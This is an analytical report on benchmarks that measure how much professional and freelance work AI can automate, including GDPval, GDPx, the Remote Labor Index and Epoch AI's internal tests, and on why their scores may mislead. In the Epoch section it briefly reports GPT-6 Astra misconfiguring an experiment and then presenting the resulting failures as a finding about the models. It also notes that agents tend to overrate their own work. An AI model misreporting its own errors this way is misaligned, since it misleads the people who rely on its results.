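The best win-or-tie rate did not follow a steady linear trend. It rose by 2.3 percentage points a month up to August 2025, by 6.6 a month for the next four months, and by 2.7 a month for the four after that. The rate of outright wins stayed closer to the earlier trend. GPT-5.2 won 50% of comparisons outright, compared with 46% if that trend had continued. Ties added another 21 points to its score, but had added only about one point to GPT-4o's.

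Even a straight line would not mean steady improvement, because percentages compress differences at both ends. Suppose a model's odds of winning or tying double with each generation, starting from a score of 14%. Its scores would be 14, 25, 39, 57, 72, 84, 91 and 95%. The odds improve by the same factor each time, but the gain in percentage points is largest in the middle. Converting the real scores to odds removes this distortion. The best model's odds rose almost sixfold in the first 15 months, threefold in the next four and twofold in the last four, which still shows a burst of progress in late 2025. It is harder to determine how much of that burst was due to the models, because the scores come from different developers' models with different scaffolds, and Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI has not stated how many judges graded the later scores.

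### When AI passes the expert

Like the automatable share, the win-or-tie rate stops at 100% and doesn't measure how far AI surpasses the expert. A manual slightly better than the concierge's and one that halves the club's booking errors each count as one win.

The scale is also too short to show a jump as AI Impacts defines it, which is at least ten years of progress at once. At the pace of 2024 and 2025, going from 0 to 100% would take less than four years. A jump from GPT-5.5's 84.9% to 100% would count as about seven months of progress.

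In practice the ceiling is probably below 100%. When OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's version. Some of the losses of later models are presumably as debatable. Brand and Burnham add that some tasks leave little room to improve on the human's work. One GDPval task is to write an email answering a question about a government savings plan, and a correct, clear answer is hard to improve on.

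The scores from April 2026 suggest that this is already a problem. GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI offers it for higher accuracy. It did better than GPT-5.5 on web research and very hard mathematics, but its GDPval score of 82.3% was 2.6 points lower. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored slightly below GPT-5.4, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro had won outright ten points more often than GPT-5.2. Either the extra computing no longer helps with office work, or GDPval can no longer measure the improvement.

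Nils Nilsson proposed a lower standard, which requires only acceptable work. By that standard, AI was already approaching the top of this scale in 2025. GPT-5 won only 39% of comparisons, but the experts who reviewed its losses rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and most often called the work acceptable but not as good as the human's. If those losses were typical, GPT-5's work was at least acceptable about 80% of the time.

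Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit because they could replace the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. GDPval-AA, a separate benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), uses much the same idea. The company gives models OpenAI's public tasks, has an AI judge compare their deliverables with each other, and uses the results to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. These ratings have no maximum, so they can show when one model is far ahead of the rest. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91% of the time.

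OpenAI's July launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), lists GDPval-AA ratings but no expert-judged GDPval score. GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,494, which implies that the newer model would win about 81% of comparisons between the two. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead of Sol at 1,760. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, include neither benchmark.

These ratings can't replace the expert-judged series. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval-AA includes no human deliverables, so a rating of 1,748 doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than a professional. Ratings also depend on the version of the test. GPT-5.5 had 1,785 points in April and 1,494 on version 2 in July, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that it had become much worse. The AI judge is another source of error. OpenAI's own automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5,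 agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. But it agreed least on the work of OpenAI's strongest models. A judge with such a bias could create or hide a lead near the top of the scale, where human experts find it hard to tell good work from better work.

### The cost of checking

Winning a comparison doesn't make AI cheaper than a person. GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks 90 times faster than the experts and at less than a four-hundredth of the cost, but someone still had to decide whether its work was good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if it falls short. The expected time is

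T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the time for the review, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert would need alone. For GPT-5, M is about 4.5 minutes, R is 109 minutes, w is 39% and H is 404 minutes. This gives 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as before and the 90-fold advantage almost disappears. With GPT-4o the expert would have been slower than without AI.

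With a success rate of 85% and the other figures unchanged, the expert would be 2.3 times as fast. Even if the model never failed, the expert would be only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. So at high success rates, further savings depend mainly on checking faster, or on trusting AI enough to skip the check. The formula probably overstates review time, since people get quicker with practice. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of the GPT-5 losses that experts reviewed.

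### Harder tasks, lower scores

Other tests of professional work give very different results. APEX-Agents, by Mercor, a company that hires experts to build AI tests, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which take experts about two hours on average. In one, the model must work out whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European privacy law. The relevant files are mixed in with documents about another client and about privacy laws elsewhere, so the model has to find them, which GDPval rarely requires.

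An AI judge grades answers in APEX-Agents with a rubric, a list of specific facts that a good answer must contain. The judge doesn't have to decide which of two reports is better, so taste matters less. But rubric scores also have a ceiling, because a model that meets every item gets full marks. An exceptional analysis receives no extra credit unless the rubric's writer anticipated it.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on APEX-Agents, 30%. By the autumn, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 75.5%. The two scores may not be comparable, because Mercor has since moved to version 1.1 of the tasks. The February score was also artificially low, because the task writers had used language models to help make the tasks harder. A test built around the weaknesses of current models can show rapid gains once developers fix those weaknesses, even if ordinary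 work was never that hard for AI.

The research firm SemiAnalysis chose even harder work to test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that basing a general test on shares of GDP or on O*NET is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where highly capable AI pays for itself, while many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark, also called GDPx, therefore leaves out government, real estate and insurance. It covers 11 domains: chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI alignment and AI self-improvement.

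GDPx is an unusual economic measure because it selects work by what its makers expect AI to earn, rather than by what people earn now. If the 11 domains count equally, chip design affects the score as much as all of software engineering, regardless of how many people work in each. The score can show whether the best models are improving at difficult, lucrative work, but not how much of the existing payroll AI could take over. The choice of domains also depends on a forecast that may be wrong.

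When GDPx came out at the start of November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 12.0%. That model doesn't seem to have an expert-judged GDPval score, but the older GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% in April. Three models have scores on both APEX-Agents and SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard.

| Model | APEX-Agents | GDPx at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | 12.0% |
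| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 8.5% |

The same models score near the top of the scale on one test and near the bottom on the other, even though both cover finance and law. On GDPx, almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law at launch. A claim like "AI can do three quarters of professional work" therefore depends almost entirely on how hard the tasks are and how strict the pass mark is.

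Low scores on GDPx leave room to measure improvement. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4% by November 26. GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6% at launch, so its successor doubled the score within weeks. On GDPval, models could have gained at most 15 more points.

Some of the difference between models' scores on GDPx comes from safety classifiers, programs that block risky requests, rather than from ability. Only some models come with them, and a blocked task lowers the score. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. They think either ranking can be defended, since customers can't use an ability that the developer has blocked. The full ranking is closer to what customers will get from AI, while the reduced one is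 a closer measure of ability.

### Which flaws distort the trend?

Brand and Burnham's main criticism of GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index is that their tasks are self-contained and one-shot, so the AI receives one complete request, works alone and hands in one result. An employee would ask what the client wants, get feedback on a draft and take account of company policy. They expect AI that improves on these tests to become more useful too, but even top scores would not show that AI can do a whole job. They expect that AI with such scores would change the job, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

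This criticism applies mainly to how high the scores are. Every model gets the same tidy files, so the test can overstate how well all of them would do in an office and still rank them correctly. OpenAI's own data suggest that it does overstate this. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI's researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

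Epoch AI also tested AI on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held it to the standards it sets for people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. A rubric score of 65% can mean that a model does two thirds of what a task requires but still finishes few tasks well enough to hand over. The tasks come from a single research organization, but they are work its staff actually had to do.

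A constant overstatement wouldn't affect the trend in scores, but the trend becomes misleading when something other than the models' ability changes between one score and the next. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are written as if it were still an earlier date. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model can look up what happened. The requests and files of the 220 scored tasks have been public since September 2025, so developers can train on them or on similar tasks. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Better scaffolds also raise later scores, but this distorts the trend only for someone who wants to measure the model alone, since an employer would benefit from the scaffold too.

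Hindsight, training on the test and better scaffolds all make progress look faster, while the 100% ceiling on scores makes it look slower. These errors won't reliably cancel, because the ceiling matters more as scores approach it, so slower gains around 85% are weak evidence that AI is improving more slowly. A sharp rise in the middle of the scale is better evidence of real improvement, provided that the tasks, judges and scaffold stayed the same.

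Test makers can also change which tests an index includes. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from its main index of AI models and added newer and harder tests, including one made up of scientific research tasks. Replacing old tests with harder ones keeps the index sensitive to new advances, but scores from before and after the change don't measure the same work.

### Work that no benchmark covers

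Even if these tests were flawless, we could learn little from them about most occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with O*NET's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Mercor had a language model match the benchmarks' test items to O*NET tasks, and counted a task as covered if at least five items matched it. Only 924 tasks, or about 5%, met that threshold, and they belong to 208 occupations. By Mercor's estimate, Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

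Benchmarks are more likely to cover tasks where total pay is high and where earlier ratings suggested that AI could help. They cover lawyers' tasks well but hardly include those of legal secretaries and court clerks, though AI seems about as well suited to them. At least one task is covered in 29 of 36 computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 12 of 89 occupations among doctors, nurses and other health care practitioners. If AI is better at the kind of work that test makers choose, applying an average benchmark score to the whole economy would overstate the share of work that AI can automate. A sudden advance in untested work could also go unnoticed.

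Mercor considers its count provisional and probably too low. It left out many benchmarks, limited the number per job family, and required most of them to have at least 25 public tasks. It also excluded benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, so coverage can fall as AI improves. If AI mastered a benchmark of court clerks' work, for example, Mercor would exclude that benchmark, and the map would show clerks' work as untested.

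## How often can AI complete a whole paid project?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI on complete freelance projects that professionals have already done, most of them for paying clients. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published it in October 2025, when the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%.

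The *Remote Labor Index* drew most of its 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire people by the job. It bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers, for $41 each on average, and kept fewer than half. A few dozen more projects came from elsewhere on the web. According to the people who did the work, a project took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average. A few large jobs raise both averages, and the most expensive project cost $22,500. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. Together, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work and $143,991, or about $24 an hour.

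RLI's projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including animation, architecture, audio production, game development and data analysis. RLI excludes physical work, teamwork, work that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. The headline score, the automation rate, is therefore not the share of all freelance work that AI can do. If RLI had included 60 writing projects and AI had completed half of them, the first top score would have been 12% instead of 2.5%.

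### Redesigning an apartment

In one project, a client wants a new bathroom and a furniture plan for an apartment. The AI receives a scan of the official floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. It must produce three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic images, a sheet showing the materials, and a 3D model the client can edit. It must also draw six furniture layouts and choose one to develop further, with separate plans for lighting, electrical outlets, floors and toilet installation. The floor plan is metric, but the client wants the furniture plans in feet and inches.

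Here the AI must use design software to make dozens of drawings and images that agree with each other, whereas the golf club manual in GDPval was a single document. A freelancer could also ask the client which layout they liked best, but RLI's standard instructions tell the AI not to ask questions.

For each project, three human evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's. They judge whether it satisfies the client's brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the work they ordered, and the majority decides. If the professional's work has a small flaw, the evaluators forgive a similar flaw in the AI's. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

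The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is less impressive than it sounds because nearly all of the AI deliverables in 2025 were failures, many of them obvious. One agent, for example, made an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. Evaluators took only 11 minutes on average, since they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI's work improves, and a model that passes 41% of projects probably produces many more borderline deliverables.

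RLI's judges answer a question similar to GDPval's, but GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons and completed only 6.3% of RLI's projects. Much of the difference is probably because GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, while RLI has far more visual and audio work.

### From six projects to 99

The project counts in this table follow from the percentages.

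| Model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | By November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
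| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported a July score of 16.1% for Fable 5, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the 16.1% covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. That score equals 35 successes, and it would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 of the 240 projects. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), adds that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators probably judged the remaining projects after Anthropic restored access, and passed three of them.

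The November scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page that compares the model with its rivals. Each of the four scores matches a whole number of projects out of 240, which suggests they cover the full set.

There are so few projects that small differences in score could be luck. This applies to Opus 5.5's one-project lead over GPT-6 Astra and to the rise from six projects to ten over the first few months. If we treat the projects as a random sample of such work, a score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points either way. But the rise since early 2026 is much too large to be chance.

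Progress sped up during 2026 when measured in percentage points, but in odds its pace was roughly constant after a slower start. The record rose by 11.6 percentage points between early 2026 and July, then by 25.5 points between July and November, a period of similar length. Measured in odds, which don't compress differences near zero, it rose about fourfold in each period.

### Did the models improve, or the scaffolds?

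The July models had much more generous limits and better tools than those of 2025. In the first round, agents could spend up to $30 per project, and the average deliverable cost $2.34. One scaffold stopped after an hour by default. In July, each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one, and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs. The spending cap was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

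The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. Once the first agent finishes a draft, the critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out.

The loop probably helped. In a sample of about 400 evaluations from 2025, 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files and 36% were incomplete, and a second agent could catch many of these mistakes just by opening the folder. But the most common problem, in 46% of deliverables, was poor quality. A critic can point out that a drawing looks childish, but that only helps if the model can draw a better one.

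The center reports that the loop improved results but doesn't say by how much. It changed the models and the setup at the same time, so its scores can't show how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would require running an old model in the new setup or a new model in the old one. The closest comparison is from 2025, when GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects in a scaffold that used typed commands and 0.8% in one that used a screen and mouse, a difference of two projects.

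In the July scores, GPT-5.5 also had the improved setup but reached only 6.3%, so the setup alone can't explain Fable 5's 15.8%. Fable 5 also completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, which had the same scaffold and time limit. Fable 5 had a higher spending cap, but the center raised it because the model costs more per token, and it set both caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them. Most of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 therefore probably comes from the model. The earlier rise from 4.2% for Opus 4.6 to 8.3% for Opus 4.8 is harder to interpret because both the model and the setup changed.

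Anthropic's page omits the scaffold, budget and judges behind the November scores. It lists Fable 5.2 as running at "high effort", a setting below its maximum, and the other models at their highest available effort. Longer reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain Fable 5.2's lead.

If the scaffold's critic loop would also have doubled the scores of older models, those models were more capable than their scores showed, and part of the rise in July came from better measurement rather than a jump in capability.

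### What AI judges got wrong

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI agent could do it. The agent opened both deliverables in the appropriate programs, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's pass mark until its combined score for four earlier models roughly matched the human evaluators' score of 3.3%, then used it to evaluate two newer models.

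| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, but it rated the new ones two to three times as high as it should have. A researcher who relied on it would have reported a gain of about 15 percentage points, when the real gain was between three and five.

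The apartment project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in design software and inspect its geometry, which is one of the things AI agents do worst. The critic loop may have made the problem worse, because the newer models had revised their work until an AI critic accepted it. The remaining flaws were probably ones that an AI judge would also miss.

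### Counting dollars instead of projects

Each project is worth the same in the automation rate, whether the client paid $50 or $22,500. Because RLI records prices, the researchers can also calculate dollars earned, the total price of the projects that AI completed. A third measure, which they call autoflation, is the percentage by which AI would reduce the cost of the whole set:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(Hᵢ, Aᵢ) ÷ Σ Hᵢ

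Here Hᵢ is the freelancer's price for project i, and Aᵢ is the cost of the cheapest AI attempt that succeeded. If every attempt failed, Aᵢ is infinite and the client pays the freelancer.

Suppose a client has three projects, priced at $100, $200 and $700, and AI completes only the $200 one, at a cost of $20. The automation rate is 33%. AI earns $200 of the possible $1,000, or 20%. The client's total bill falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18%.

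In 2025, AI agents looked less capable when measured by dollars earned than by automation rate. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money ($1,720), because its six projects averaged only $287 each. The models' ranking also changed. Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (five versus four) but earned less ($858 versus $1,180).

SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark from early 2025, scored models mainly by how much money they could earn from more than 1,400 Upwork software jobs with a combined price of $1 million. The jobs ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. Weighting by price keeps a model from getting a high score by doing only small, easy jobs.

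When projects are weighted by price, a few expensive ones can dominate the score. RLI's $22,500 project accounts for almost 16% of the total value. An AI that learned to do only that project would raise its share of dollars earned by almost 16 percentage points and its automation rate by 0.4 points. A large jump in dollars earned could therefore come from a single building plan or animation. The automation rate is steadier because each of the 240 projects counts equally.

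A high price doesn't necessarily mean that a project is hard for AI. Prices in RLI rise with the hours a project took, but the July models did no worse on longer projects, and possibly slightly better. The Center for AI Safety notes that the models still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The center concludes that time horizons don't work for this kind of labor. Tadepalli's conversion of time horizons into a share of work assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, so these results are a problem for extending it from AI research to other jobs. The July models' performance on longer projects also suggests that the gap between dollars earned and the automation rate may have narrowed since 2025, but the July and November results include only the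 automation rate.

Prices can also be compared with the cost of AI, but autoflation makes AI look cheaper than it would be in practice because it leaves out failed attempts and the cost of checking. Failed attempts hardly mattered when each one cost $2.34. But if a client gave every project to Fable 5 and each attempt reached the $150 cap, a 15.8% success rate would mean spending about $950 on AI for each acceptable deliverable, compared with $633 for the average freelancer. The real cost was lower because most attempts stayed under the cap. Still, a rising automation rate does not by itself show that AI has become cheaper than people.

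Finally, the recorded prices are what clients paid at the time or, in some cases, what the professional considered fair. Like the base-year weights described earlier, they stay fixed when AI makes the work cheaper, so dollars earned can keep rising even if the market price falls sharply. The measure also doesn't depend on whether clients still hire people for these projects, although *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting.

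### Two thirds of a job

Epoch AI instead tests models on its own staff's work in its Epoch Automation Reports, and scores them by the percentage of rubric items their work meets. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks but completed only 17.9% and 20.8% of RLI's projects.

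Hong and colleagues report that, despite the 65% average, Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it. The items a model misses may also be the hard ones. For example, AI could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

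Two AIs with the same average score can also differ greatly in how many whole tasks they complete. Suppose one AI meets 65% of the items on each of ten tasks, while another meets every item on six tasks and 12.5% of the items on the other four. Both average 65%, but an employer could hand six tasks to the second AI and none to the first.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports both an average score and a pass rate for the same 122 professional tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon averages 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra averages 73.1% to Opus 5.5's 71.6%, but passes one fewer task. Part of the gap between Epoch AI's scores and RLI's therefore probably comes from the scoring rule, and the rest from differences in the work.

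Partial credit is more useful for noticing progress early, because a model can improve a great deal before anyone would accept its work. An all-or-nothing score can stay near zero until the last flaws disappear, then rise steeply. RLI's researchers therefore also had evaluators compare different AI agents' deliverables, and used the results to calculate Elo ratings. These showed newer models improving in 2025, when the best agent completed only six projects. Human professionals are fixed at 1,000, and Manus, the best agent at the time, scored 509. AI can eventually score above 1,000, so the ratings don't stop at human level as the automation rate does.

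All-or-nothing acceptance comes closer to measuring labor substitution, since a client who has to hire a freelancer to redo the work has not replaced anyone. But the automation rate can understate how much labor AI could save when people finish its work. If AI completed the apartment project except for the toilet installation plan, RLI would count the project as a failure, even though a designer might need only an hour to finish it.

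Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Its staff now partly automate that step in their own work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average score can stay at 65% even as AI takes over more tasks.

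## Can steady technical progress cause a sudden rise in automatable work?

The amount of automatable work can rise suddenly even when the technology improves steadily. This can happen when a job's output is worthless unless AI gets every step right, and when AI becomes cheaper than people at many tasks at about the same time. How sudden the rise is depends largely on how much the jobs differ.

### Fifty steps without a mistake

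Suppose a job has n steps, AI gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, the chance of getting three right is p × p × p, and so on:

completion rate = pⁿ

This assumes that all steps are equally hard and that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The table shows what happens to a 50-step job if AI's error rate halves every year.

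| Year | Error rate per step | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 2% | 36% |
| 4 | 1% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 78% |

The yearly gain in AI's success rate on individual steps would shrink from four percentage points in the second year to half a point in the fifth, but the share of whole jobs it completes would rise from almost none to most in three years.

The rise can even qualify as a jump by AI Impacts' definition. Suppose the error rate was 16% the year before the table begins, when AI completed about one job in 6,000. A straight line through that result and the table's first result would rise by 1.5 points a year. If the next test took place two years later, its result of 36% would be about 21 years ahead of that trend, even though the error rate had halved every year. An exponential extrapolation would be too high instead, predicting a completion rate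 above 100% after one year.

The rise comes later for longer jobs, but it is no more sudden. When the error rate per step is small, halving it changes the completion rate to roughly the square root of its previous value, whatever the number of steps. Raising the completion rate from 10% to 90% therefore takes about four and a half halvings for both a 50-step job and a 5,000-step job.

The best Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. By the same rule, cutting the error rate per step to about a quarter would be enough to cause that rise, however many steps the projects have. The investor Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, cites a similar result from Figure, a maker of humanoid robots. Figure says that training on video of people raised the share of tasks its robot fully finished from 9% to 56% in 30 homes the robot had never seen. That rise also fits a cut in the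 error rate to about a quarter. These are rough estimates, because real tasks differ in length and difficulty, but they suggest that a 16-fold rise in a score could come from a fourfold drop in the error rate.

Differences in job length smooth the rise across a whole economy. If equal amounts of work came in jobs of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 steps, the share that AI could complete over the same five years would be 17, 24, 32, 39 and 46%. The share rises steeply for each length of job, but at different times, so the total grows by seven or eight percentage points a year. A sudden rise in scores on a benchmark with tasks of similar length is therefore weak evidence of a sudden rise in automatable work overall.

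### O-rings

The economist Michael Kremer based a theory of production on the same multiplication. His 1993 paper "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" takes its name from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. For each task, Kremer defines a quality q, the share of the product's full value that one can expect to remain after a worker has done the task. Leaving aside capital and the number of workers, expected output is

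output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × value of a perfect product

Kremer used the theory to explain why companies tend to group workers of similar skill, and why modest differences in skill can go with large differences in wages and output. In his model, doing one task better is worth more when the other tasks are done well.

A modest advance in one skill can make a large amount of work automatable if AI already has all the other skills the work requires. Suppose an AI gets each of 49 steps in a 50-step job right 99.9% of the time but succeeds at the last step only 10% of the time. It completes 9.5% of jobs, and would complete 86% if its success at the last step rose to 90%. The same improvement would hardly help an AI that gets each of the other 49 steps right 92% of the time, because its completion rate would rise only from 0.2% to 1.5%.

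Before that advance, though, a company can have a person do the weak step and the AI do the rest, which gives a completion rate of about 95% if the person makes no mistakes. When the advance comes, the jump appears only in the number of jobs AI can do alone, while an index that counts tasks rises by just a fiftieth.

### Catching mistakes

In most office work a mistake doesn't ruin the job if someone notices it in time. If AI or a human reviewer catches and repairs a fraction c of the mistakes, the error rate that matters is

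remaining error rate = error rate × (1 − c)

Repairing three quarters of the mistakes lowers an 8% error rate to 2%, so AI completes 36% of the 50-step jobs instead of 2%. In the table, the same improvement takes two years. If c stays the same from year to year, the rise begins earlier but is just as steep.

A sudden improvement in checking has a much larger effect. If AI went from repairing none of its mistakes to repairing 90% of them, its completion rate would jump from 2% to 67%, but a test of only its first attempt at each step would show no change. This would be a real advance in ability, but it could come from a better scaffold, such as the critic loop that the Center for AI Safety added to the Remote Labor Index.

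Another option is to have the AI attempt the same task several times. At a completion rate of 13%, ten independent attempts have a 75% chance of producing at least one good result. This helps only if the client can easily recognize the good result and the attempts don't all fail for the same reason. For example, an AI that misreads a floor plan on one attempt will probably misread it on the others.

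Mistakes also tend to cluster in certain jobs. If AI makes no errors in half of all jobs and has an error rate of 4% per step in the other half, the average error rate is 2%, but AI completes 56% of the jobs, compared with 36% if every job had the average rate. Clustering lets AI complete some jobs earlier and others later, which makes the overall rise more gradual.

### Cheaper than a person

A fall in AI's cost can also cause a jump. Suppose people charge $10 to $12 for each task in a set. If AI costs $16 a task, it is cheaper than people for none of them. Halving that cost to $8 makes AI cheaper for all of them, so the cost-competitive share rises from 0 to 100%.

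If people instead charge from $1 to $100 per task, AI's cost has to fall by a factor of 100 between automating the first task and the last, which takes between six and seven halvings. The last column of this table assumes that as many tasks cost between $1 and $10 as between $10 and $100.

| AI's cost per task | Share won, people charge $10–12 | Money saved, people charge $10–12 | Share won, people charge $1–100 |
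|---|---|---|---|
| $32 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| $16 | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| $8 | 100% | 27% | 55% |
| $4 | 100% | 64% | 70% |
| $2 | 100% | 82% | 85% |

Cost savings rise more gradually than the share of work that AI can do at a competitive cost, because AI that has only just become cheaper than a person saves very little. If the AI's cost for a task drops from $12.01 to $11.99, a customer who pays a person $12 saves one cent. An index of the share would count that task in full, while autoflation, the Remote Labor Index's measure of cost savings, would hardly change.

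A single occupation can resemble the narrow case. In the earlier example of a country's tax preparers, every return costs about $150 in labor, so AI becomes cheaper for all million returns almost at once. The range is wider across occupations. Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, a newsletter, reports that at current prices AI is far cheaper than human programmers, while people remain competitive in call centers and data entry. AI has therefore undercut some of the best-paid office workers before undercutting some of the worst-paid.

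Automatable work can rise suddenly even when human costs vary widely, because AI's cost per completed job depends on its reliability. If an attempt costs $2 and AI completes about 2% of jobs, each success costs about $129. If the error rate halves and AI completes about 13%, each success costs about $15. When people charge from $1 to $100, the share of jobs that AI can do more cheaply then rises from zero to 41%. This calculation leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded. It also assumes that every job has 50 steps, and differences in length would again make the rise more gradual.

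### What robots can do and what they cost

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform about three quarters of physical tasks in the US but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. It defines robots as autonomous machines that sense and act in the physical world.

The 74% figure is a share of physical work, while the 0.3% figure is a share of all work. According to 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the study, the researchers analyzed 19,000 tasks in about 900 occupations and weighted them by working time and employment. Physical tasks take up 46% of all working time, and robots can do 74% of that, or 34% of the total. The 0.3% should therefore be compared with 34%.

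The standard for "can perform" is generous, because a task counts even if a robot can do it only in a place designed for robots, such as an assembly line. The researchers distinguished these places from orderly places that robots share with people, such as a warehouse, and from unpredictable places, such as a street. According to Palihapitiya, about two thirds of the 34% is work that robots can do only in places designed for them, which leaves roughly 11% of working time that they could take over elsewhere.

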